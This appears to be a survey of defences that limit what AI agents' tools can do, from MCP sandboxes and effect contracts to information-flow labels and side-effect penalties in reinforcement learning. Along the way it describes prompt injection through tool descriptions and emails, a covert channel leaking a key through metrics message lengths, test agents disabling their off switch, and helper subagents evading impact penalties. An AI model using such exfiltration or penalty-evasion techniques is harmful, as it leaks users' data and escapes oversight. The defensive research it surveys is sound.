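AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, enforces declarations for MCP servers while they run. Each server has a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, using terms modelled on Android's app permissions. A server with only the `write_file` tool would need one entry, `mcp.ac.filesystem.write`. Other entries cover deleting files, contacting the network, running commands and using devices such as a camera.

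When the server starts, the user narrows each entry to a specific folder or web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a Docker container, an isolated environment that contains only the approved folders and settings. Firewall rules block connections to all but the approved addresses. The developer doesn't have to change the server's code.

Servers don't yet come with these manifests, so the researchers had language models write them from source code for 296 of the 300 most popular servers in a public directory. Of these servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. A ban on network connections would break most of them, while a rule against sending data after reading a secret might not.

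To check the results, the researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, 74% of whom never replied. Developers gave a verdict on 21 manifests and judged 17 of them (80.9%) correct. With so few verdicts, the true figure could plausibly be from 60% to 92%, even if the developers who replied were typical. The researchers also wrote 48 manifests by hand. The generated versions agreed on 787 of 816 entries, but only 28 of the 48 matched completely. Most of the differences were entries missing from the generated manifest, which would block a legitimate action rather than allow a harmful one.

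Generating a manifest from code can also lead the sandbox to permit an unwanted effect. A model that reads `write_file` carefully will find the metrics call and list network access as something the server needs. The manifest would be accurate, and the sandbox would permit the message once the user approved the address. The user would at least learn that the address exists.

The researchers tried AgentBound against several malicious or vulnerable servers:

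| Attack | Stopped? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A server steals a private login key | Yes | The sandbox can block the key file or the connection |
| A fake Google Maps server contacts another address | Yes | The address isn't on the approved list |
| A clock tool's description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers | No | The transfer uses a permitted connection |
| An attacker inserts database commands into a WeChat server's input | No | The server needs its database |

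In a public collection of ten other vulnerable servers, AgentBound stopped the attacks on six and some of those on a seventh. The sandbox added little delay, an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 on a Linux machine, plus up to about 400 milliseconds when a server started.

AgentBound installs a server's package before it turns on the firewall rules, so a malicious installation script could probably send out anything already in the container. The design also relies on Docker and the Linux kernel having no flaw that lets a program escape the container.

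### Limits that change with each call

AgentBound's limits apply to a whole server, so `write_file` gets network access if it shares a server with a web search tool. The design by Adam and colleagues at Brown sets limits for each call instead.

First, a program analyses the tool's source code and summarises which arguments can influence which effects. For `write_file`, the path can influence a file write, and the text can influence both a file write and a network write.

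The network write is the metrics message. The summary links it to the text but doesn't show that only the text's length affects what the tool sends. The summary may also include effects that never happen, because exact analysis is impossible.

The summary also can't show which file a call will write, so the developer wraps the write in a small sandbox that takes its limits as an extra argument. Another analysis checks that the tool passes these limits on unchanged and identifies any effects that have no sandbox.

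The host makes the decision. Before each call, it compares the summary with a policy. The team's example has four rules:

1. Forbid everything.
2. Allow network writes.
3. If the user wants to edit files, allow file writes inside the workspace folder.
4. If the session involves sensitive data, forbid network writes.

This policy lets `write_file` send its metrics and write inside the workspace when the project is open source. If the project is confidential, the host rejects the tool because the summary includes a network write outside any sandbox.

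The team tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with a legitimate and a harmful version. In the first, the model saved an API key in the wrong folder. The second involved `write_file` and its metrics call. In the third, the agent published a project containing a secret key. They replayed recorded conversations so that every method received the same input.

| Protection | Legitimate versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
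|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox for the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis and sandboxes for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Code analysis alone made only one mistake, rejecting every file write in the scenario with the API key because it couldn't tell where a write would go. The combined design also handled the publishing scenario more precisely, since it could hide the file containing the key and let the rest of the project be published. The test shows that the parts work together, but it provides little evidence of how often they would fail in practice, because it covered only three scenarios and the researchers supplied the policies.

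If the tool runs on somebody else's computer, the host also needs evidence that the server is running the code that was analysed, which published source code alone does not provide. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware on the server signs a fingerprint of the running program and the host compares it with the fingerprint of the analysed version. This would work only for servers with suitable hardware and operators willing to use it.

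The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, and the team expects more false rejections for Python and JavaScript. Its network limits apply to whole domains, so it can't let an agent read posts on a social network without also letting the agent publish posts there.

### Policies with explicit prohibitions

The order of the rules seems to matter in the Brown team's example. The rule that forbids everything has to give way to the permissions below it, but the ban on network writes has to override one of them. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, avoids this ambiguity:

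```
permit (principal, action == Action::"write", resource in Folder::"project");
forbid (principal, action, resource in Folder::"billing");
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does, regardless of the order of the rules. A company can therefore block changes to its billing folder with one `forbid` rule, and no team can override it by adding a `permit` rule. Making an exception requires changing the `forbid` rule itself.

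However, Cedar skips any rule that causes an error, such as by mentioning a missing attribute, so a `forbid` rule with such an error blocks nothing. Developers can catch many of these mistakes by checking the rules against a schema in advance.

Progent applies `allow` and `forbid` rules to agents' tool calls. A rule can name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. It could stop `write_file` from writing to the billing folder, but it couldn't block the metrics message, because that message doesn't appear in the arguments. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) identifies the same gap in a group of systems that includes Progent and AgentBound, and proposes effect contracts to fill it.

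### A guarantee that depends on true contracts

An effect contract lists every effect that a particular call could have, including effects on other services. For a call that emails a summary to Bob, the contract would include disclosing the summary to Bob. If the user has permitted disclosure only to Alice, a monitor refuses the call.

Let Effects(c) be what a call c actually does, κ(c) its contract, and C the effects that the user has permitted for the task. Wei and Xiong prove that every effect that occurs is in C if two conditions hold:

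1. Every contract is true, so Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c) for every call.
2. Every effect goes through a monitor that allows the call only if κ(c) ⊆ C.

The theorem holds because any effect of c is in κ(c), since the contract is true, and κ(c) is within C, since a monitor checked it. A host uses the same reasoning when it compares a tool's declared footprint with a user's prohibitions. The theorem adds a clear list of what a company would still have to establish.

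The metrics message breaks the first condition. If the contract for `write_file` lists only the file at `path`, the gateway approves the call and the message goes out without an error. Wei and Xiong would require the service's operator, or an auditor it has authorised, to sign each contract for a specific version of the service. The signature identifies who made the promise but is not evidence that the promise is true. The monitor also gets the version number from the service, so a dishonest operator could change the code and keep reporting the old number.

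The second condition requires a monitor on every route to an effect. Wei and Xiong cite a measurement of 7,973 remote MCP servers, 40.55% of which offered tools without authentication. A server that doesn't identify its callers can hardly check what each one may do. The framework is a proposal, and nobody has measured how it performs in use.

A monitor that can observe a tool's effects doesn't need a contract to block them. For example, an operating-system sandbox can block a connection that nobody declared. A gateway can inspect only the call, so it has to rely on the contract for information about its effects. Contracts are therefore most useful for remote tools, though they are also hardest to verify for those tools.

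### Permitted calls with harmful content

A permitted call can do harm even when the contracts are accurate and a monitor covers every route. For example, `write_file` could create a test file exactly as declared, and that file could delete a database when somebody runs it.

*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of an email add-on that always calls `send_email(body)` and comes with written instructions telling the model how to compose the body. A harmless version provides a fixed template, while a malicious one tells the model to copy in a password from its conversation. Both versions have the same code and interface, so inspecting these before installation can't distinguish them. If the user has permitted emails to the recipient, a monitor that checks only the action and the destination will allow both.

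PACE therefore examines each call just before it runs. It compares the call's declared effects with what the user authorised, and searches the arguments for known secrets, including encoded copies. On eight benchmarks, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. The tested version can restore a call that one of its two checks has blocked, whereas the proofs are for a stricter version. The search also misses secrets that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

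Liu's experiments show the same gap. Both designs blocked direct transfers of personal data to a destination that wasn't supposed to receive it. But when the agent read the data and then passed it as ordinary text to the same destination, both allowed the call because the agent had permission to write there.

Liu tried two remedies, and each blocked some legitimate work. The first restricted where an agent could send anything after reading sensitive data. This stopped the leak but also blocked an unrelated meeting summary, because the agent had read a calendar earlier. The second gave the agent a reference to the sensitive text instead of the text itself. The agent could no longer copy the text into a message, but it also couldn't show the text to a user who was entitled to read it. An agent that had already obtained the text from another source could still send it to any permitted destination.

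## Harms that no single tool's declaration can rule out

In Liu's experiments, an agent leaked personal data by reading it with one permitted call and writing it out with another. A leak like this can happen even when every tool's declaration is true. Suppose an agent has these two tools, with accurate MCP annotations:

| Tool | What it does | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `openWorldHint` |
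|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | Returns matching emails from the user's mailbox | `true` | Not applicable | `false` |
| `post_update` | Adds a post to a public web page | `false` | `false` | `true` |

The developers could also truthfully declare that `search_mail` sends nothing to anyone but its caller and that `post_update` reads no private data. Suppose the user asks the agent to look up the date of the office party and post it. One email, from a stranger, tells the agent to include the latest password-reset link in its post. If the model follows this instruction, the link appears on a public page. Neither tool has broken its declaration, because the model copied the link from one tool's result into the other's argument.

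*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is the best-known description of this danger. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. `search_mail` supplies the first two, since anyone can email the user, and `post_update` supplies the third. Willison argues that MCP makes this combination easy to create by encouraging people to mix tools from different sources, and that people who mix tools can stay safe only by avoiding the combination. A single server can also supply all three parts, as GitHub's MCP server did when it could read public issues written by strangers, read private projects and publish changes.

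The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol agree that the safety of a tool such as `search_emails` depends on what other tools the agent has. They quote a reader's suggestion that tools declare `reads_private_data`, `sees_untrusted_content` and `can_exfiltrate`, so that a host can prevent any chain of actions from combining all three. The host would then identify a risk that no single developer could declare, but it would need accurate declarations from all of them.

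Rules about combinations can easily be too broad. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) lists ten combinations of powers to forbid in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code. One combination is reading files and sending data over the network. Most of the popular MCP servers in the AgentBound study need both powers, so this rule would flag them even when each is installed alone.

The same movement of data can also be what the user wants. *MCPHunt* (2026) gives agents ordinary tasks with no attacker and tracks fake secrets that the agent reads in one place and writes in another. It distinguishes copies that the task required from those where the agent could have left the secret out. A tool's developer could not make that distinction in advance.

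### Why one run can't reveal a leak

The user wants a guarantee that nothing confidential in the mailbox affects what the public sees. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined this kind of guarantee and called it noninterference. Let w be a sequence of commands from various users, and let P(w) be the same sequence without the commands from group G. Let out(u, w) be what user u sees after w. Group G doesn't interfere with group H if

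out(u, w) = out(u, P(w)) for every sequence w and every user u in H.

In other words, deleting everything that G did would make no difference to what anyone in H sees.

For the mailbox, we can compare two runs that differ only in one confidential email, which reports whether a merger has gone through. Here are three possible agents:

| Agent | Post if the merger succeeded | Post if it failed | Leak? |
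|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Party on Thursday" | "Party on Thursday" | No |
| B | "Party on Friday" | "Party on Friday" | No |
| C | "Party on Thursday" | "Party on Friday" | Yes |

Anyone who knows how agent C works can infer the merger result from the date of the party. But each run of C is identical to a run of A or B, and neither A nor B leaks anything. A rule that judges runs one at a time would have to accept every run of A and B, so it would also accept every run of C.

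*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives that name to requirements that apply to a whole set of runs. Noninterference is one of its main examples. The paper contrasts it with a ban on writing to the network after reading a file, which each run obeys or breaks on its own. This is why the monitors in Schneider's theorem can enforce the ban but not noninterference.

Hyperproperties also complicate tool updates. A new version of a tool that does only things the old version could do still satisfies the old bound. But Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A new version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the old one couldn't have done, yet it leaks the secret every time. A host that asks the user again only when a tool's bound grows would not ask about this update.

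A tester can look for leaks by running two copies of a system with different secrets. If the outputs of a deterministic system differ, it leaks, but a match covers only that pair of secrets. Language models complicate the comparison because they can give different answers to the same input. Li and colleagues therefore define noninterference for agents as a limit on how well an observer can tell the two cases apart. They use this definition as a standard for comparison and don't claim that PACE meets it. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) runs copies of MCP tools to control what data their requests carry, but it can't copy a tool that somebody else hosts.

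### Labelling data

A host can't try every possible mailbox, but it can use information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it goes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a version from Microsoft called FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it.

Anything the model derives from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one email, and Ben, Chloe and Dan may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. If either email is untrusted, so is the summary.

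Before each call, an ordinary program checks the labels against the tool's policy, which draws on two rules:

1. A consequential action, such as a payment, must depend only on trusted data.
2. A call may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Under the second rule, the agent can't publish anything the model wrote after reading a confidential email. This stops agent C, but it also stops agent A, which leaks nothing. Like an effect system, the labels err on the side of caution.

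An agent that had read one untrusted email could do very little under these rules, so FIDES keeps untrusted results out of the main model's sight. Suppose the user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague:

1. The agent calls `read_emails`. FIDES stores the emails and gives the model only a variable name, `#read_emails_0`.
2. The agent asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents of that variable. FIDES stores the summary as `#query_llm_0`.
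3. The agent calls `send_message` with the colleague's name and `#query_llm_0`.

A malicious email can spoil the summary, but it can't change the recipient or cause another call. If the agent needs to learn something from the emails, such as whether they contain a meeting request, it can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, so the attacker controls at most one bit of what the main model reads. TACIT's protected data type hides text in a similar way.

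CaMeL, another system from 2025, is stricter. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's main model writes a plan as code, and that the plan can't depend on what the tools return. Citing both CaMeL and FIDES, the paper reports that such defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

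| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with label rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without rules and 21 against FIDES without rules. With the rules on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The rules therefore provide the security, and hiding data mainly recovers some of the lost usefulness. Averaged over the four settings, the rules reduced the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

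Some of the failures are intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted. The perfect security score also depended on the researchers marking every field that the benchmark's attacks use as untrusted. A company labelling its own data wouldn't have a list of those fields.

### Fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that task completion alone undervalues these defences, because an ordinary agent needs a person to approve its consequential actions. An agent with labels needs approval only for calls that break a rule. They built a successor to FIDES called Prudentia, and compared four agents using OpenAI's o3-mini:

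| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary, with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia's tool descriptions label whether a call is consequential, sends data out or is always allowed, so the model can avoid reading untrusted data before a call that requires a trusted context. This result is more encouraging for declarations than CAREFUL-Bench, where small models seemed to ignore effect hints. But Prudentia also gives the model examples, a planning tool and a new way of asking for permission, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects from those of the descriptions.

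A new kind of permission, endorsement, lets the user declare a piece of untrusted data trustworthy. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, endorsing it once can replace ten approvals. But a user who endorses a malicious email removes the protection from every action that follows from it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for a small language of agent programs, but the guarantee is unconditional only for plans that never endorse untrusted data. Both attacks that succeeded in the paper's tests exploited endorsement.

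Labels also accumulate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Sightline* (2026) tries to keep only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. On AgentDojo, no attack got past a rule requiring trusted data when Sightline was used. However, it lost necessary labels in a small fraction of attack cases, so it gives up some certainty to reduce false alarms.

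FIDES and Prudentia both trust the tools' code. To label results correctly, FIDES also needs a list of the stored data each tool may read and change, which is in effect a footprint. If that footprint omits the metrics message, the message would go unchecked, as it would with effect contracts. Accurate declarations therefore matter more when data is tracked between tools, because one false declaration can undermine the protection of a whole session.

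### Covert channels

An agent can reveal a secret through its choices without copying any of it. If it looks up the weather in Oslo only when a confidential email confirms a trip there, anyone who can see its requests can infer the trip. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks. They argue that full noninterference would essentially mean banning public actions after any step that may have read a secret, which they consider too restrictive.

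Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the data reaching the program's owner. In one example, the program hides data in the amount of its bill, a copy of which goes to the owner. In another, the program alternates between calculating and using the disk, and a second program reads the message from changes in the computer's speed. Lampson called this second path a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication. Unlike a program that gives wrong answers, one that leaks data usually leaves the customer no evidence.

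The metrics message from `write_file` resembles the bill. An attacker who controls the model can change the reported length by adding spaces to the text. With 1,024 possible lengths, each message carries 10 bits, so 13 calls are enough to send a 128-bit key to someone who can read the metrics. Limiting the tool to reporting a name and a number slows the leak but doesn't stop it. If the host also rounded every length to one of four values, each message would carry two bits and the key would take 64 calls.

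Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as an easier alternative to closing them. *AgenticOS* (2026) applies this approach to agents by sending requests at fixed times, padding outputs to fixed sizes and requiring templates for sensitive work. Even so, an agent can pass on a little information by choosing between two equally good summaries. A declaration that a tool "reveals nothing" is therefore unlikely to hold, but a declared limit on the number of bits it reveals per day might be achievable.

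### A trip that breaks the budget

Data tracking doesn't help with a harmful call that carries no data, such as the example delete command in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*. Calls can also do harm together without leaking anything. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that has 1,500 euros to book a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at once. Each price is within the budget, but the total is 1,600 euros. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid 900 euros for a trip that won't happen.

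Both booking tools worked correctly, but neither could have declared that it wouldn't exceed the budget, because neither had access to the other's price. Wei and Xiong give a simpler case, in which two agents share permission for one purchase and each buys something. They propose that the host reserve money from a shared budget before each purchase. Reserving 900 euros for the flight would leave 600, which is too little for the hotel, so the host would refuse the second booking. The spending would stay within the budget, but the user would have a flight and nowhere to stay.

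The trip is an example of one of eight anomalies that Trofimov and Novikov list:

| Family | Anomaly | Example | What the tool could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Duplicated effect | A payment times out, and the agent pays again | An idempotency key |
| Uncertainty | Missing effect | The agent assumes a payment succeeded, but it failed | A status query |
| Uncertainty | Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund without knowing whether it paid | A refund that first checks for the payment |
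| Workflow | Residue | A trip falls through, but the ticket is non-refundable | A hold, or a cancellation that returns the money |
| Workflow | Premature effect | A job offer goes out before a manager rejects it | A preview or a hold |
| Workflow | Contaminated effect | Invitations name a room that the agent later gives up | Stable identifiers for tracking what depends on the room |
| Interaction | Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible versions of a file | A declared scope and a way to put changes in order |
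| Interaction | Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | Control over when outsiders see the offer |

In the uncertainty family, the host doesn't know the outcome of a call. It can repeat the call, continue as if it had worked or try to undo it, and each choice can cause one of the three anomalies. In the workflow family, an effect outlasts a cancelled task, happens too early or leads to another effect that shouldn't have happened. The interaction family covers clashes with other agents and reactions by outsiders. Trofimov and Novikov believe that the three families cover every loss of control their model can represent, but they haven't proved it.

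### What richer declarations could fix

For the trip, the most useful addition would be a read-only price quote. The host could add up the two prices and stop before buying anything if the total is over budget. If prices might change, it could place temporary holds on the seat and the room, then confirm both only if the total fits the budget. Even a statement that the flight is non-refundable would help, because the host could then book the flight last.

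Features such as holds are harder to provide than a declaration that a tool won't cause a particular side effect, because a developer can't add a hold by editing the tool's description if the airline doesn't support one.

MCP's four annotations don't fully express any of the features in the table. Tasks, an experimental addition from November 2025, give the host a handle for checking on a long-running call. This helps when the call's outcome is uncertain, but the message containing the handle can get lost, which leaves the outcome as uncertain as before.

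Trofimov and Novikov also identify four limits on what a host can guarantee when it can only call a tool and can't see or control what happens inside it:

1. **Unknown outcomes.** If the tool provides no reliable way to find out what happened, every way of finishing the task risks an anomaly. Abandoning the task without a refund can leave a payment behind. Waiting avoids the risk, but the task may never end.
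2. **Irreversible conflicts.** If two agents make conflicting changes that nobody can undo, there is no general way to repair the result. Something has to put the changes in order beforehand.
3. **Reactions by outsiders.** Once someone has seen an effect and acted on it, undoing the effect doesn't undo the reaction.
4. **Several irreversible effects.** A host can't make purchases from two companies happen as a single step. If it crashes after the first, it may be unable to complete the second or reverse the first. Both companies' tools would have to support a preparation step followed by a joint commitment.

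They derive these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs to later work. Better tools could overcome the first and fourth, and a service that orders changes could prevent the conflicts in the second. No declaration can remove the third. If a supplier has bought materials because of an offer, withdrawing the offer doesn't undo the purchase. Wei and Xiong point out the same problem with disclosed information, since revoking someone's access doesn't take back what they have already read.

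A host can hold an effect back, as Atomix does. For example, it can keep a job offer in the outbox until the manager approves it. But an agent negotiating a price can't hold back its offer, because it has to make the offer to find out how the other side will respond.

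## Avoiding side effects that nobody listed

The methods described so far depend on somebody specifying in advance what a call may or may not do. Researchers who train agents by trial and error have looked for ways to make an agent avoid damage that nobody thought to mention.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and settling on whatever earns the most points. If it earns points only for moving the box, and a vase of water stands in the way, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can deduct points for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody is likely to think of every such case.

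A reward that doesn't mention the wall gives it a value of zero, so the robot will damage the wall to finish a second sooner. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. A designer could list every side effect in a board game, because the rules fix everything that can change, but in an open world there is always another item to add. This is another instance of the frame problem.

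A designer can instead penalise change in general and make the reward for the task large enough to outweigh the penalty for the changes it requires. Amodei and colleagues considered deducting points for any difference from the starting state, but pointed out that a robot penalised this way would also resist changes that nature or other people cause. The penalty would also depend on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

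"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising a robot's power to do harm, so that it wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics even if it didn't plan to use the water. This resembles least privilege, except that the robot limits itself. The best-known measure of such power, empowerment, doesn't work well here. It measures how precisely an agent can control what happens, so a button that cuts electricity to a million houses adds only one bit. A robot could even lower its score by smashing a vase now, because that removes the option of smashing it later.

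### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed measuring what an agent has made harder to reach. Let s be the current state and s′ a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Let R(x; y) be γᴺ if the agent needs N steps to get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can never get there. The discount factor γ is at most 1. The penalty, called relative reachability, is the average loss over the set S of all states:

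d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

At each step the agent receives its normal reward minus β times this penalty, where β sets how much side effects matter. The agent can still make an irreversible change if the reward is large enough. An outright ban on irreversible changes would be too strict, because it would rule out tasks like making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

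Here is a small example. The agent starts at S and has to reach G, and V holds a vase that breaks if the agent steps there:

```
S  V  G
.  .  .
```

The agent can stand in five squares while the vase is intact and in all six once it has broken, which makes 11 states. From S it can reach all of them. After breaking the vase it can reach only the six with a broken vase, even if it keeps moving after it gets to G. With γ = 1, the penalty is therefore 5β/11 for stepping on V and zero for going around. The direct route takes two moves and the detour takes four. If each move loses one point, the agent goes around without being told that vases matter whenever 5β/11 is more than 2, which means β is more than 4.4.

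Earlier methods penalized the agent only for losing the ability to return to its starting state, so breaking one vase drew the same maximum penalty as breaking a hundred. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated boards, includes a test in which the agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it stays stuck, or sideways, which takes slightly longer. Neither choice lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box. On a scale from 0 for the unsafe route to 1 for the safe one, agents with the older penalty scored 0, the same as agents with no penalty, while agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

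### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability treats all states alike and requires comparing every pair of them. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which replaces states with a handful of auxiliary goals. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it should remain about as able to pursue them as before.

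Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing for one step. Then:

- penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
- scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)
- AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R is the reward for the actual task, and λ has the same job as β.

On the same grid, suppose one auxiliary goal gives a point for each time step with the vase intact, and the other gives a point for each time step in the lower-left square. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless run of points is worth 10. At S, the values are:

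| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Move right, breaking the vase | Move down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vase intact | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Be in the lower-left square | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 9.81 | 0.9 |

The scale is 18.1, so the penalty is 0.54λ for breaking the vase and 0.05λ for moving down. Over the whole trip to G, the penalty is 0.64λ for the direct route and 0.18λ for the detour.

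The example uses a goal that mentions the vase, but Turner and colleagues chose their goals at random. In a test with a crate and a corner, five random goals were enough. Random goals can work because breaking the vase removes every state with an intact vase, which affects nearly any goal that values some of those states.

The formula penalizes moving down, even though that helps with the second goal, because it counts gains as well as losses. It counts gains because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost anything, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. But counting gains can also hold the agent back from changes that people would welcome.

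Turner and colleagues compared several agents on five small boards. An ordinary agent pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. The form of relative reachability they tested failed the off-switch test and one involving a conveyor belt. AUP passed all five when the agent planned with a perfect model of the board, but a version that learned from experience disabled the off switch.

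### SafeLife

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) points out that these methods had mostly run on boards simple enough for a program to keep a table of every state. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, but its reward doesn't depend on what happens to the fragile green patterns nearby. The researchers measure side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those in a copy of the level where the agent never acted.

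Agents trained only on the reward completed 76% of the removal task in levels without random growth and caused 27% of the maximum possible disruption. On the creation task, they completed 48% and caused 35% of the maximum disruption. A simple penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state reduced disruption in creation levels to 21%, but also reduced completion to 42%.

AUP did better on some tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. The table compares AUP agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

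| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% as many | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% as many | Lower |
| Create patterns, with random growth | 39% as many | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% as many | About the same |

The researchers tested these agents on the levels they had trained on. In separate tests, agents trained on more levels tended to cause more side effects, though still fewer than agents without a penalty. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers. When the penalty was too large, the agent stopped moving.

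### Choosing a baseline

Every penalty of this kind compares the world with some alternative, and each of the obvious choices leads to bad behaviour:

| Baseline | The alternative | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the agent began | The agent prevents changes that others make |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own result |
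| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent ignores harm that has become the default |

Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem with comparing against the starting state on a board modelled on a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. The agent only has to walk to its goal, but agents with either new penalty also took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. The researchers called this interference. SafeLife agents behaved similarly in levels where new yellow patterns kept growing. Without a penalty, an agent on the removal task disturbed the yellow patterns by 9% of the maximum, about what chance alone would produce. With the simple penalty, it disturbed them by 91%, because it kept destroying new growth to return the board to its starting state.

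If side effects are measured against what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent has no reason to stop a customer from eating sushi, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. But this comparison causes a problem if the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. To remove that deviation, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which the researchers called offsetting.

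The stepwise baseline fixes this by penalizing each action only once. However, if an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole just after the drop, and by the time it lands, the fall is already part of the baseline. The agent therefore has to predict what would happen next with and without its latest action. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road stops steering at any point, the car will crash, so compared with doing nothing, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty.

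Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found another gap in the stepwise method. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The method penalizes the agent for the predicted damage when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They recommended comparing with inaction from the beginning, as the older method did.

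That brings offsetting back. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both cancel a consequence of something the agent did. People want the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back, because they know the rescue was the point of the task. A general measure of change doesn't include that information.

### Harm through another agent

AUP measures what the agent itself can do, so it can miss harm caused through another agent. *Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could get powerful, argues that an agent can often build a second agent without triggering the penalty, and that the second agent could then reshape the world without triggering it either.

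*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* sets up the problem on a grid with a red button. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on the button, so the goal's value depends on how far the agent is from the button. A helper built by the agent could rearrange everything else, and the penalty would be zero as long as the agent's own route to the button stayed the same length. With more auxiliary goals, it would be more likely, though not certain, that the penalty applied to the helper's work and to the steps of building the helper.

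This objection was fairly far-fetched for a robot on a grid, but a coding agent can start a script or another agent with a single command. If a host measures only what the agent's own calls do, it will miss whatever the script does an hour later.

### Future tasks and human feedback

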